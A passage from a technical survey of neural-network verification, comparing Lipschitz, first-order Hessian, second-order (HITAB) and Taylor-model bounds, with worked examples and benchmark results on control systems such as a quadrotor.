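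The sign of the second derivative is harder to use when there are several inputs, because the function may bend upwards in some directions and downwards in others. If the upper Hessian bound has no positive eigenvalue, the quadratic upper bound is concave and standard optimisation finds its maximum. If the eigenvalues have mixed signs, Sharifi and Fazlyab can still maximise the quadratic exactly over a Euclidean ball by searching over a single multiplier. If the input set is a box, they first enlarge it to the enclosing ball, which keeps the bound sound but makes it somewhat looser.

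The centre also isn't always the best place for the tangent. Finding the best point is a non-convex problem, but Sharifi and Fazlyab derive a shift towards the worst corner of the box. This shift can't make the bound worse if the bound on upward curvature is at least as large as the bound on downward curvature. In the running example with M = 2.320, their formula allows a shift of up to 0.0115 and lowers the output bound from 0.3164 to 0.3120. The best point, near x = 0.513, would give 0.3114.

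### The Hessian of a deeper network

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived an exact formula for the Hessian of a network of any depth. It is a sum with one term for each hidden layer i:

∇²f(x) = Σᵢ Bᵢᵀ diag(Fᵢⱼ σ″ᵢⱼ) Bᵢ.

Bᵢ is the Jacobian of the values entering layer i's neurons with respect to the network's input. Fᵢⱼ is the derivative of the final output with respect to the output of neuron j in that layer, and σ″ᵢⱼ is the neuron's curvature at the value it receives. Each neuron contributes its curvature, multiplied by the square of how strongly the network's input affects it and by how strongly it affects the final output. The input's effect is squared because the second-derivative term scales with δ², so doubling a neuron's input weights quadruples its contribution.

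With one hidden layer, B and F are fixed weight matrices. In a deeper network they change with x, and several uncertain quantities multiply each other. The usual solution is to bound the size of each factor and give up the signs:

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ ‖Bᵢ‖² · maxⱼ(hᵢⱼ|Fᵢⱼ|),

where hᵢⱼ is the largest absolute curvature of neuron j in layer i. Singla and Feizi bound ‖Bᵢ‖ by the product of the layer norms and |Fᵢⱼ| by a product of absolute weights, with the steepest slopes of the activations in between. The result is a single number that holds for every input.

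Sharifi and Fazlyab make the bound local by using only the slopes and curvatures that can occur in the given input set. They also replace the product of norms for ‖Bᵢ‖ with local LipLT, their Lipschitz method that keeps some of the signs. Singla and Feizi had tried a simpler localisation for deeper networks, with one slope limit and one curvature limit for all neurons, but it did not significantly improve on the global bound.

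The layer formula is loose for the two-neuron network because it applies the larger curvature limit to both neurons and does not account for the partial cancellation between their contributions. The input weights 2 and 1 give ‖B‖² = 5, and the output weights have absolute value 1. With local curvature limits of 0.742 and 0.764, the formula gives 5 · 0.764 ≈ 3.82, barely better than the global 3.849.

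### Why depth makes the bound loose

The formula squares Lipschitz bounds that already get looser with every layer. If each layer makes the bound on ‖Bᵢ‖ twice as loose, it makes the corresponding term in the Hessian bound four times as loose. The bounds on |Fᵢⱼ| add more error because they are computed as if all paths from a neuron to the output affected the output in the same direction. Adding the terms loosens the bound further, since it treats every layer's worst case as occurring at the same input and with the same sign.

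Singla and Feizi measured the effect on digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. They compared their upper bound with a lower bound, the largest Hessian eigenvalue found at any of the test images, and averaged both over pairs of labels:

| Activation | Hidden layers | Lower bound on curvature | Upper bound on curvature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 |
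| Sigmoid | 3 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| Tanh | 1 | 12.8 | 108 | 8 |
| Tanh | 2 | 133.8 | 17,768 | 133 |
| Tanh | 3 | 913.7 | 37,148,156 | 40,657 |

The curvature could be higher between the test images than at them, which may explain part of the gap. But a gap of a factor in the thousands makes the bound useless in practice. With M = 343,582, even if the Lipschitz constant exceeded the gradient norm by 10, the first-order bound would be tighter than the Lipschitz bound only up to a radius of about 0.00006.

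Even with local bounds, Sharifi and Fazlyab's method took much longer on deeper networks. To enclose the reachable set of small random tanh networks, it needed 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three.

### Why ReLU networks are excluded

Taylor's theorem requires the gradient to change continuously, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps at each kink, and no finite M can bound a jump. Setting M = 0 because the Hessian is zero on each flat facet would therefore be unsound. For example, ReLU has value 0 and slope 0 at c = −0.1, so the formula with M = 0 would give an upper bound of 0 everywhere, although ReLU is positive for positive inputs.

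ReLU's kink can be smoothed by replacing it with ln(1 + eᵏᵗ)/k, which approaches ReLU as k increases. But the largest second derivative of this function is k/4, so a close approximation needs a very large M. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi handled the kinks by constructing a quadratic function that provably stays below the network's output. On one such network, this method certified an average distance of 0.592, compared with 0.501 for CROWN, but took more than ten times as long per image.

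### Distances to the decision boundary

For classifiers, Singla and Feizi use the curvature bound to find how far an image x₀ is from the nearest input with a different label. Let f be the lead of the correct label over a rival, so that the decision boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. For a number η, they minimise

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)

over all inputs x. On the boundary the second term vanishes and the expression is half the squared distance. Its minimum over all inputs can't be larger than that, so it gives a lower bound on the distance for any η.

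This minimum would normally be as hard to find as the distance itself, but the sum is convex if |η| ≤ 1/M, because its first term curves upwards at rate 1 in every direction and its second curves downwards at a rate of at most |η|M. Gradient descent can then find the global minimum. The algorithm searches for the best permitted η by bisection. If the resulting minimiser lies on the boundary, the lower bound is the exact distance.

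A similar argument finds the worst input inside a ball, and therefore the exact output bound, whenever the computed minimiser lies on the ball's surface. A smaller M allows a wider range of η, so both methods work better on networks with low curvature.

Since the bound on M is a simple function of the weights, training can reduce it. Singla and Feizi add a penalty γM to the ordinary loss. Without the penalty, they found the exact distance to the boundary for 2.24, 0.12 and 0.01 per cent of digit images on sigmoid networks with one, two and three hidden layers. With it, these shares rose to 44.17, 22.59 and 19.53 per cent. On the penalised networks, they also found the worst input at radius 0.5 for every image. The penalty reduced ordinary accuracy by up to three percentage points.

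Singla and Feizi contrast this with ReLU networks, for which finding a worst case exactly is computationally hard. The contrast is weak because they solve the problem only on networks trained to make it easy. Their result doesn't contradict Bournez and colleagues' hardness result for smooth activations, which concerns the worst case over all networks.

The average certified distances show how much the method depends on training. Here the penalty is γ = 0.01, and both methods certify the same sigmoid networks:

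| Hidden layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | standard | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 | standard | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | standard | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 1 | curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 2 | curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 3 | curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

On standard networks, the curvature certificate outperforms CROWN only when there is one hidden layer. With the penalty, it also outperforms CROWN on deeper networks. The penalty also improves CROWN's results, but much less.

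Networks trained with the penalty on worst-case inputs reached a certified accuracy of 69.79 per cent with one hidden layer and 53.19 per cent with three, at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Training methods based on intervals and linear relaxation reached about 45 per cent at both depths. These experiments used small, fully connected networks and simple images. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of the comparison because shallow, fully connected networks classify it poorly.

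### Splitting the box

Splitting the box improves the first-order bound faster than the Lipschitz bound. In the running example, with the exact global Lipschitz constant of 1 and the global curvature limit of 3.849, the excess over the true maximum is:

| Equal parts of [0.4, 0.6] | Lipschitz bound | First-order bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.0065 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.0014 |

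Doubling the number of parts halves the excess of the Lipschitz bound and cuts that of the first-order bound to about a quarter. Reducing the excess to 0.001 takes about 100 parts with the Lipschitz bound and six with the first-order bound.

Sharifi and Fazlyab build a branch-and-bound verifier on the first-order bound. For each box, the verifier computes both this bound and the Lipschitz bound and keeps the smaller. The Lipschitz bound takes almost no extra time, because the Hessian bound already requires Lipschitz constants. It may be tighter on large boxes, but the first-order bound becomes tighter as the boxes shrink.

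Sharifi and Fazlyab also improve on f(c), the lower bound that ReachLipBnB uses. They take a step from the centre along the gradient and use the lower Hessian bound to guarantee a minimum gain. In the running example, the step moves x from 0.5 to 0.523 and shows that the maximum is at least 0.3001. The upper bound is 0.3006, so this gives the maximum value to within 0.0005 without any splitting.

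Otherwise the search follows ReachLipBnB. It always splits the box with the largest upper bound and is complete up to a chosen tolerance. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared two splitting rules, one that cuts the longest side and one that tries every side and keeps the cut that gives the best bound. On a small control problem, the rules needed 679 and 714 boxes respectively, but the second took more than three times as long because of the extra trials.

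The input set can also be a zonotope. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine function, so the verifier can treat that function as an extra first layer of the network. For a linear system controlled by a network, the next state is a linear function of the current state plus the network's contribution. The linear part's second derivative is zero, so only the network affects M.

### Experiments on two control systems

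Sharifi and Fazlyab compared their verifier with ReachLipBnB on two such systems. The double integrator is an object that moves along a line while the network sets its acceleration, so its state consists of a position and a velocity. The quadrotor's state has six numbers, and its network, with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, must steer it past two spherical obstacles. Both networks had learned to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The verifiers enclosed the reachable set over five time steps for the double integrator and ten for the quadrotor, with a tolerance of 0.01:

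| System | Bounds used | Boxes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Lipschitz only | 1,900 | 0.95 |
| Double integrator | Lipschitz and first-order | 600 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor | Lipschitz only | 4,890,000 | 678.5 |
| Quadrotor | Lipschitz and first-order | 930,000 | 385.8 |

On the quadrotor, using the gradient reduced the number of boxes by a factor of 5.3 but the time by a factor of only 1.8. Each box took about three times as long because the verifier had to compute a gradient as well as an output. Having fewer boxes also saves memory. ReachLipBnB exceeded its limit of 20,000 open boxes on the quadrotor, while the new verifier proved that the vehicle avoids both obstacles, so it is unclear whether ReachLipBnB's figures in the table come from completed runs.

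Entesari and Fazlyab later reran the first-order method on the quadrotor and needed 908,000 boxes and 320 seconds, close to the original result. Fazlyab worked on both papers, so the rerun is not an independent replication.

### The choice of Lipschitz estimator

The comparison above changes the estimator as well as the bound, since ReachLipBnB used LipSDP and Sharifi and Fazlyab's verifier used local LipLT. When their verifier also uses LipSDP, it needs only 460,000 boxes and 181 seconds on the quadrotor, as the earlier comparison of estimators showed. With the same estimator on both sides, the first-order bound therefore needs about a tenth as many boxes and just over a quarter of the time, a larger saving than in the main comparison.

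A poor estimator can cancel the advantage. With the product of norms, the first-order verifier took 711 seconds, slightly longer than ReachLipBnB, although it examined only a third as many boxes. The estimator matters this much because M contains the squares of the hidden layers' Lipschitz constants.

At the stricter tolerance of 0.001, the results for the first-order verifier were:

| System | Lipschitz estimator | Boxes | Total time (seconds) |
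|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | product of norms | 4,100 | 1.39 |
| Double integrator | local LipLT | 2,200 | 1.03 |
| Double integrator | LipSDP | 2,200 | 1.83 |
| Quadrotor | product of norms | 2,300,000 | 954 |
| Quadrotor | local LipLT | 1,700,000 | 663 |
| Quadrotor | LipSDP | 1,100,000 | 455 |

The ranking at a tolerance of 0.001 is the same as at 0.01, but the numbers of boxes differ less. On the quadrotor, replacing the product of norms with LipSDP cut the number of boxes by a factor of 3.6 at 0.01 and 2.1 at 0.001. One likely reason is that ½Mε² shrinks faster than the gradient term as the boxes get smaller, so an error in M matters less late in the search.

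## When is it worth using the second derivative itself?

The first-order bound uses the actual slope at the centre of the box but replaces the curvature with a worst-case bound, M. Singla and Feizi's measurements showed that M can be far too large in deep networks. The software that computes gradients can also compute the Hessian, which gives the actual curvature at the centre. A verifier can use this Hessian if it can also bound how much the Hessian changes across the box. Entesari and Fazlyab's verifier, HITAB (Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds), uses this idea.

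### A quadratic model with a cubic remainder

Let T be a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, so that

‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ T‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For a function of one input, T is a bound on the size of the third derivative. If c is the centre and δ the distance moved from it, then

f(c + δ) ≤ f(c) + ∇f(c)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f(c)δ + (T/6)‖δ‖³.

The first three terms are the second-order Taylor polynomial, and the last one bounds its remainder. At a fraction s of the way from c to c + δ, the Hessian has changed by at most Ts‖δ‖. The second derivative along the path multiplies the Hessian by δ twice, so it has changed by at most Ts‖δ‖³. Integrating this bound twice along the path gives the factor 1/6.

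To turn this into an output bound, we need the largest value of the right-hand side over the whole input set. Entesari and Fazlyab consider that problem intractable in general, because the quadratic part may bend upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They therefore maximise each term separately. For a ball of radius ε this gives

f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½λ₊ε² + (T/6)ε³,

where λ₊ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Comparing this with the first-order bound, f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½Mε², shows that the second-order bound is at least as tight whenever

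ε ≤ 3(M − λ₊)/T.

The gain from HITAB depends on how far M exceeds the curvature at the centre of the box. If M were exact for every box, it would approach the size of the Hessian at the centre as the boxes shrank, and the gain would be small wherever the strongest curvature is upwards.

Once HITAB has computed the second-order bound, it has everything required for the Lipschitz and first-order bounds, so it computes all three and keeps the smallest.

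For a box with half-widths r₁, …, rₙ, the second-order bound becomes

f(c) + Σ rᵢ|∂f/∂xᵢ(c)| + ½nμ₊ + (T/6)(Σ rᵢ²)^(3/2).

Here μ₊ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after multiplying each entry ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ by rᵢrⱼ, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. If all sides are equal, the condition for beating the first-order bound stays the same, with ε as the distance from the centre to a corner. On a long, thin box, the second-order bound can be looser than the first-order bound even if T is zero. For example, with two inputs of half-widths 1 and 0.1 and a Hessian equal to M times the identity matrix, the curvature term is M in the second-order bound but only 0.505M in the first-order bound. HITAB keeps the smallest bound, which protects it in such cases.

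### Bounding the Hessian's rate of change

The constant T has to hold for the whole network, and HITAB computes it layer by layer. The recursion needs two simpler constants for each layer: P, a Lipschitz constant of the layer's outputs, and Q, a Lipschitz constant of their Jacobian. P comes from LipLT. Q comes from a composition rule that Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived from the chain rule. If g feeds into h, the Jacobian of the combined function has the Lipschitz constant

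Q_g P_h + Q_h P_g².

HITAB extends this rule by one derivative. Consider a neuron with weights w₁, …, wₘ, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the largest absolute first, second and third derivatives of its activation. For tanh these are 1, 0.770 and 2. Let Qᵢ and Tᵢ be the constants for the gradient and the Hessian of the i-th output of the previous layer. The neuron's own constant is then

T = s₃‖w‖³P³ + 2s₂‖w‖²PQ + s₂‖w‖P Σ|wᵢ|Qᵢ + s₁ Σ|wᵢ|Tᵢ.

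Each term bounds one way the neuron's Hessian can change as the input moves. The first term covers changes in the activation's curvature, and the second covers changes in the earlier layers' Jacobian, which multiplies that curvature on both sides. The third covers changes in the activation's slope, which scales the curvature inherited from earlier layers, and the fourth covers changes in that inherited curvature. The recursion starts at the network's input, with P = 1 and Q and T equal to zero. For the last two layers, Entesari and Fazlyab use a combined formula that is tighter than two separate steps.

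This bound cubes a Lipschitz constant, while the Hessian bound of the previous section squares it. If P is twice too large, the first term is eight times too large. The bound can be loose even when P is exact. For a chain of single tanh neurons with weight 1, the recursion gives 2, 5.8 and 11.3 for one, two and three layers, while the third derivative at x = 0 has size 2, 4 and 6.

HITAB computes these constants once, before it starts splitting boxes, and they hold for every possible input. That is more than the remainder bound requires, because its derivation only compares the Hessian at c with the Hessian elsewhere. Entesari and colleagues had already defined "anchored" Lipschitz constants, which fix one of the two points, for functions and their first derivatives. The global Lipschitz constant of tanh is 1, but the constant anchored at x = 2 is below 0.582. For the second derivative of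 the running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), the exact global constant is 14, while the constant anchored at 0.5 is about 5.8.

Entesari and Fazlyab believe theirs is the first tractable algorithm for bounding T in a neural network, although automatic bounds on higher-order remainders are older. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) encloses a function in a Taylor polynomial of any chosen degree whose last coefficient is an interval. It builds the enclosure recursively from enclosures of the elementary operations that make up the function. HITAB instead summarises the remainder of the whole network in one number, which it can reuse for every box.

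### The running example

At the centre of [0.4, 0.6], the second derivative of the two-neuron network is f″(0.5) ≈ −1.832. The network's third derivative is 8 tanh‴(2x) − tanh‴(x). On this box, tanh‴ is at most 0.667 for the first neuron and at least −0.970 for the second, so the third derivative is at most 8 · 0.667 + 0.970 ≈ 6.304. It is positive throughout the box, so T = 6.304 is valid there. Because f″(0.5) is negative, λ₊ = 0, and the second-order bound is

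0.2995 + 0.0535 · 0.1 + 0 + (6.304/6) · 0.1³ ≈ 0.3059.

The first-order bound that uses only the size of the second derivative was 0.3164, so the Hessian helps. But the first-order bound that also uses the sign, and maximises slope and curvature together, was 0.3006, much closer to the true maximum of 0.3003. HITAB uses the exact curvature at the centre but maximises the slope and curvature terms separately. The curvature term has its maximum, zero, at δ = 0, and the slope term has its maximum at δ = 0.1, so the downward bend does not lower the bound. Using only the fact that f″ is never positive gave 0.3048, which is better than HITAB's result because it needs no cubic term.

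Maximising more of the terms together, with the same derivatives and the same T, recovers most of the loss:

| Terms maximised together | Upper bound on f | Excess over the true maximum |
|---|---|---|
| none (HITAB) | 0.3059 | 0.0056 |
| slope and curvature | 0.3013 | 0.0010 |
| slope, curvature and remainder | 0.3003 | less than 0.00001 |

The quadratic model with its cubic remainder is therefore extremely accurate here, and almost all of HITAB's error comes from separating the terms.

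With one input, even the third derivative is unnecessary. *Sharp Taylor Polynomial Enclosures in One Dimension* (2023) shows that the last coefficient has a single narrowest interval. If we stop at the quadratic term, this interval is about [−1.004, −0.822] in the running example, and its upper end gives an output bound of 0.3003.

HITAB's global constants loosen the second-order bound only slightly on a box this small. The recursion gives 2 · 2³ = 16 for the first neuron and 2 · 1³ = 2 for the second, so T = 18 for the network, and the bound rises from 0.3059 to 0.3078. With this T, the second-order bound proves f(x) ≤ 0.35 within a distance of 0.233 from the centre, compared with 0.149 for the first-order bound. If we take LipLT's value of 2 for the global Lipschitz constant, the second-order bound is the smallest of the three up to a radius of 0.64. The first-order bound is the smallest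 between 0.64 and 1.01, and the Lipschitz bound is the smallest beyond 1.01.

### Why the error is still quadratic

A cubic remainder suggests that halving a box should cut the error to an eighth. Separate maximisation prevents this. On a small ball where the gradient is not zero, the function reaches its maximum almost exactly in the direction of the gradient. The curvature that matters is the curvature in that direction, which we can call κ. HITAB uses λ₊ instead, as if the steepest direction were also the one that bends upwards most. This leaves a gap of about

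½(λ₊ − κ)ε²,

which shrinks only with the square of ε. The first-order bound has the same kind of gap with M in place of λ₊. HITAB therefore reduces the factor in front of ε² but usually not the power. The gap disappears only if the gradient happens to point in the direction of strongest upward curvature.

Splitting the running example's box shows this. Both columns use global constants, M = 3.849 and T = 18, and give the excess over the true maximum:

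| Equal parts of [0.4, 0.6] | First-order bound | Second-order bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0238 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.0065 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

Increasing the number of parts from one to eight reduces the excess of the second-order bound by a factor of about 66. This is close to the factor of 64 that three halvings would give for a quadratic error, and well short of the 512 they would give for a cubic one.

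The gap can be avoided on a ball, because maximising any quadratic function over a ball (the trust region problem) can be done efficiently, although the problem isn't convex. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) reduces it to a short series of eigenvalue computations, with a total running time close to that of a single one. The algorithm is randomised and returns a nearly optimal point, which gives a lower bound on the maximum, but a proof requires an upper bound. The search over a single multiplier that Sharifi and Fazlyab use for their own quadratic bounds provides one, because every permitted multiplier gives a valid upper bound. Adding (T/6)ε³ to this upper bound would give a second-order bound with cubic error.

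Boxes are harder because each side adds a constraint. Sharifi and Fazlyab replace the box with the ball around it, but this brings back a quadratic error. Entesari and Fazlyab report that tighter numerical maximisation brought only modest gains for the extra computation in their experiments, which all used boxes. They leave better methods for balls to future work.

### What the Hessian costs

HITAB needs a new Hessian for every box. With n inputs, the Hessian has n² entries. That is 36 entries for the quadrotor's six inputs, 614,656 for a digit image with 784 pixels, and over 9 million for a CIFAR-10 image. Standard software builds the Hessian from n Hessian-vector products, each taking a small multiple of the time for one gradient. Finding all the eigenvalues then takes time that grows like n³.

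Power iteration and the Lanczos method can estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from Hessian-vector products without building the matrix. These estimates are usually below the true value until they converge, so a sound bound must also cover their error. Entesari and Fazlyab found that using the explicit Hessian was faster on their small problem and used it throughout.

The cubic remainder term also grows with the number of inputs. If every input has half-width r, the term is (T/6)n^(3/2)r³, or about 3,660Tr³ for 784 pixels. The second-order bound is then the tightest of the three only when the box is very small.

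### The quadrotor experiment

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB on the six-dimensional quadrotor of the previous section, with the same network architecture and number of time steps. The baseline is Sharifi and Fazlyab's first-order method, and both methods take their basic Lipschitz constants from LipLT. These are the means and standard deviations over ten runs, with the average time per box worked out from the means:

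| Tolerance | Method | Boxes | Time (seconds) | Time per box (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First-order | 908,000 ± 36,500 | 320.4 ± 13.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 ± 9,300 | 108.7 ± 11.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | First-order | 1,613,000 ± 113,800 | 555.0 ± 44.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434,800 ± 26,400 | 531.4 ± 37.1 | 1.22 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, HITAB uses 7.6 times fewer boxes and takes about a third as long. At 0.001 it uses 3.7 times fewer boxes, but the difference in running time is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's running time, so there is no clear gain in speed.

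HITAB's advantage in the number of boxes halves at the stricter tolerance, which requires smaller boxes, even though Entesari and Fazlyab expect second-order information to help most on small boxes. This fits the quadratic gap, since the advantage of a bound with a truly cubic error should grow as the boxes shrink. The gradient term, which is identical in both methods, also makes up more of the bound on small boxes.

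A better Lipschitz estimator may save as much time as using the Hessian. With LipSDP, Sharifi and Fazlyab's first-order method took 181 and 455 seconds at the two tolerances. HITAB was faster at the looser tolerance and slower at the stricter one, but the comparison is rough because the times come from separate experiments. HITAB could also use LipSDP.

The evidence for HITAB comes from this one benchmark and one baseline. The experiment doesn't include CROWN, GenBaB or any other linear relaxation method, or vary the network's depth, which strongly affects T. The Hessian is also small because the quadrotor has only six inputs. The program ran on a CPU, and Entesari and Fazlyab think a GPU version could be much faster.

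## What changes when Taylor models are built layer by layer?

HITAB's remainder constant T covers the whole network at once and gets looser with depth. Taylor models instead give each neuron a polynomial and an error interval and update both at every layer, much as interval bound propagation updates a plain interval.

### Arithmetic with Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f on an input box D is a polynomial p and an interval I such that

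f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D.

Its order k is the highest degree that p may have. If a second function g has the Taylor model (q, J), then f + g has the Taylor model (p + q, I + J). Multiplication is harder, because p·q can have twice the permitted degree. The standard rule, which Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) set out in *POLAR*, collects all terms of p·q above degree k in a polynomial r. The new polynomial is p·q − r, and the new error interval is

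I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r),

where B(p) is an interval that contains every value of p on D. Dropping r from the polynomial would be unsound by itself, so the rule adds its range to the error interval.

To pass a Taylor model through tanh, we first bound the range of the neuron's input. We replace tanh with its Taylor polynomial at the centre of that range and use the next derivative to bound the remainder. We then substitute the input's Taylor model into this polynomial, using the rules for sums and products.

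In the running example, let δ = x − 0.5, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. At order 2 the neurons have the Taylor models

tanh(2x): 0.76159 + 0.83995δ − 1.27940δ² + [−0.00089, 0.00089]

tanh(x): 0.46212 + 0.78645δ − 0.36343δ² + [−0.00016, 0.00016].

Subtracting them gives

f(x): 0.29948 + 0.05350δ − 0.91597δ² + [−0.00105, 0.00105].

The slopes nearly cancel, but the error intervals add up. The polynomial peaks at 0.3003, and adding the error gives an output bound of 0.3013. The second-order expansion of the whole network gave the same bound when we maximised slope and curvature together, because with only one hidden layer there are no successive hidden layers to compose.

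Composition starts with the second layer. Suppose the network applies another tanh to f(x). Its Taylor polynomial contains the square of f(x) − 0.29948, and squaring produces the terms −0.0980δ³ + 0.8390δ⁴. These exceed order 2, so their range, [−0.00010, 0.00018], goes into the error interval of the square. The final result is

tanh(f(x)): 0.29083 + 0.04898δ − 0.83926δ² + [−0.00102, 0.00100].

The upper bound is 0.2926 and the true maximum is 0.2916. About 95 per cent of the error comes from the first layer. The second tanh multiplies that layer's error interval by its own slope, 0.915.

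For the same two-layer network, HITAB's recursion with plain matrix norms gives T ≈ 112 and hence a remainder of 0.019, about 18 times as large as the Taylor model's. Much of the difference arises because HITAB's constants are global, whereas a Taylor model uses only the range of inputs each neuron receives.

### Where the error accumulates

Building Taylor models layer by layer requires all the coefficients for every neuron, whereas the end-to-end expansion requires only the output's value, gradient and Hessian at the centre, plus one number for the remainder. A degree-3 polynomial in six variables has 84 coefficients, which is manageable, but a degree-2 polynomial in 784 pixels has 308,505. Layer-by-layer Taylor models are therefore mainly useful for networks with few inputs.

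Taylor models preserve the dependence between neurons in their polynomials but not in their error intervals. Affine layers widen the error intervals exactly as in interval bound propagation, so their width would double every two layers in the earlier example, where layers compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Huang and colleagues warn that if the remainder explodes, the method degrades to plain interval analysis.

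### Automatic remainder bounds

Streeter and Dillon's algorithm in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* uses a different kind of remainder. Their introductory example is exp(x²) for x in [−0.5, 0.5], expanded to degree 2 around 0.2. Let d = x − 0.2 and v = x². The algorithm first uses interval arithmetic to find that v lies in [0, 0.25]. It then writes v exactly as 0.04 + 0.4d + d² and encloses the exponential function on that range:

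exp(v) lies in 1.0408 + 1.0408(v − 0.04) + [0.5135, 0.5588](v − 0.04)².

Inserting the polynomial for v produces terms up to d⁴. Since d lies in [−0.7, 0.3], the term d³ lies in [−0.7, 0.3]·d² and d⁴ lies in [0, 0.49]·d². The algorithm merges both into the quadratic coefficient and obtains

exp(x²) lies in 1.0408 + 0.4163d + [0.8173, 1.5382]d².

A Taylor model adds the same error interval at every point of the box. Streeter and Dillon multiply the interval by d², so the error is zero at the centre and small near it. They also use the narrowest possible enclosures for functions such as exp, where earlier work on Taylor models used looser ones based on derivative bounds.

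The example also shows that, on a wide box, both kinds of polynomial bound can be looser than the intervals they are meant to improve. The quadratic upper bound reaches 1.503 at x = −0.5, while plain interval arithmetic gives exp(0.25) ≈ 1.284, which is exact because x occurs only once in the formula.

De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) had already encountered this problem in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*. To find the action with the highest predicted reward in reinforcement learning, they needed to maximise a network's output over a box. Taylor models were accurate on small boxes, but their remainders became very large on big ones, and raising the order could make this worse. Their remedy, the polynomial set method, bounded each neuron with one polynomial above and one below, neither of which could leave the neuron's interval. In their tests on tanh networks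 the polynomials were straight lines, so the method resembles CROWN, which appeared nine years later.

The tests used batches of 250 random networks with one hidden layer and up to three inputs. With two or three inputs, the polynomial set method found the maximum fastest. With one input and few neurons, plain intervals were faster because each box took less computation.

### Networks that control a physical system

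Most work on Taylor models for networks concerns closed-loop verification, in which a network controls a physical system, called the plant. At the start of each control period, the network reads the state x and computes a control u, which stays constant until the next period while the state follows a differential equation that depends on x and u. Whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable in general, so verifiers compute a set that contains every state the system can reach within a fixed number of periods.

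For each period, a verifier first bounds the network's output over the current set of states. It then computes a flowpipe, which encloses every path the plant can take from those states under those controls during the period. As in ReachLipBnB, the set at the end of one period is the input set for the next, so looseness accumulates.

A simple loop shows how fast this can happen. Let the next state be x + 0.1u, let the network compute u = −x, and let x start in [−1, 1]. The state shrinks by 10 per cent per step and lies within 0.0052 of zero after 50 steps. A verifier that passes on only the range of u adds [−0.1, 0.1] in the first step, so its set grows by 10 per cent per step and is about [−117, 117] after 50 steps. Each range of u is exact for the set it was computed from, but it doesn't record that u = −x.

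A Taylor model avoids this by writing both x and u as polynomials in the initial state x₀. After the first step, the state is exactly x₀ − 0.1x₀ = 0.9x₀. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this a functional over-approximation, in contrast to a range over-approximation. Functional over-approximation often gives tighter flowpipes for large initial sets, nonlinear plants and long time horizons, but computing with polynomials in many variables takes a lot of computation.

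### ReachNN, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR

ReachNN approximates the whole network with one polynomial and bounds the error using a Lipschitz constant and samples from the input space. The number of samples grows quickly with the number of input dimensions, and Huang and colleagues note that such methods don't scale beyond a few dimensions.

Because the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the original Verisig can rewrite the network as a dynamical system. It then passes this system and the plant to Flow*, a tool that computes flowpipes with Taylor models. The method was demonstrated on one controller trained with reinforcement learning and one that imitates a model predictive controller, but Huang and colleagues report that it works only for very small systems. Verisig 2.0 passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer, which makes better use of the network's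 structure but requires differentiable activations. It also rewrites the Taylor models in better-suited variables to slow the growth of the remainder, though Huang and colleagues still consider composition a frequent source of overestimation.

POLAR, their own tool, allows any continuous activation by using Bernstein polynomials as well as Taylor polynomials. On an interval [a, b], the Bernstein polynomial of order k is a weighted average of the activation's values at k + 1 equally spaced points:

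p(z) = Σₛ σ(a + s(b − a)/k) · C(k, s) · (z − a)ˢ(b − z)ᵏ⁻ˢ/(b − a)ᵏ,

where s runs from 0 to k and C(k, s) is the binomial coefficient. This needs no derivatives. To bound the error, POLAR samples it at m points and adds L(b − a)/m, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the activation. Since a neuron has only one input, the samples lie along a line, and POLAR avoids the growth that limits ReachNN.

For ReLU, no sampling is needed, because ReLU is convex. Its Bernstein polynomial therefore never lies below it, and the gap is largest at the kink. On [−1, 1], the polynomial of order 1 is the upper line of linear relaxation, with a gap of ½ at z = 0. The polynomial of order 2 is (z + 1)²/4, with a gap of ¼. Lowering it by ⅛ gives a Taylor model with the error interval [−⅛, ⅛]. The gap between ReLU and its Bernstein polynomial shrinks slowly at higher orders and is still 0.137 at order 8.

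POLAR also represents remainders symbolically. It stores the linear maps that act on an error interval and multiplies their matrices before taking absolute values, so errors can cancel across layers. In the example with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the product of two such matrices is the identity, so the error interval no longer grows.

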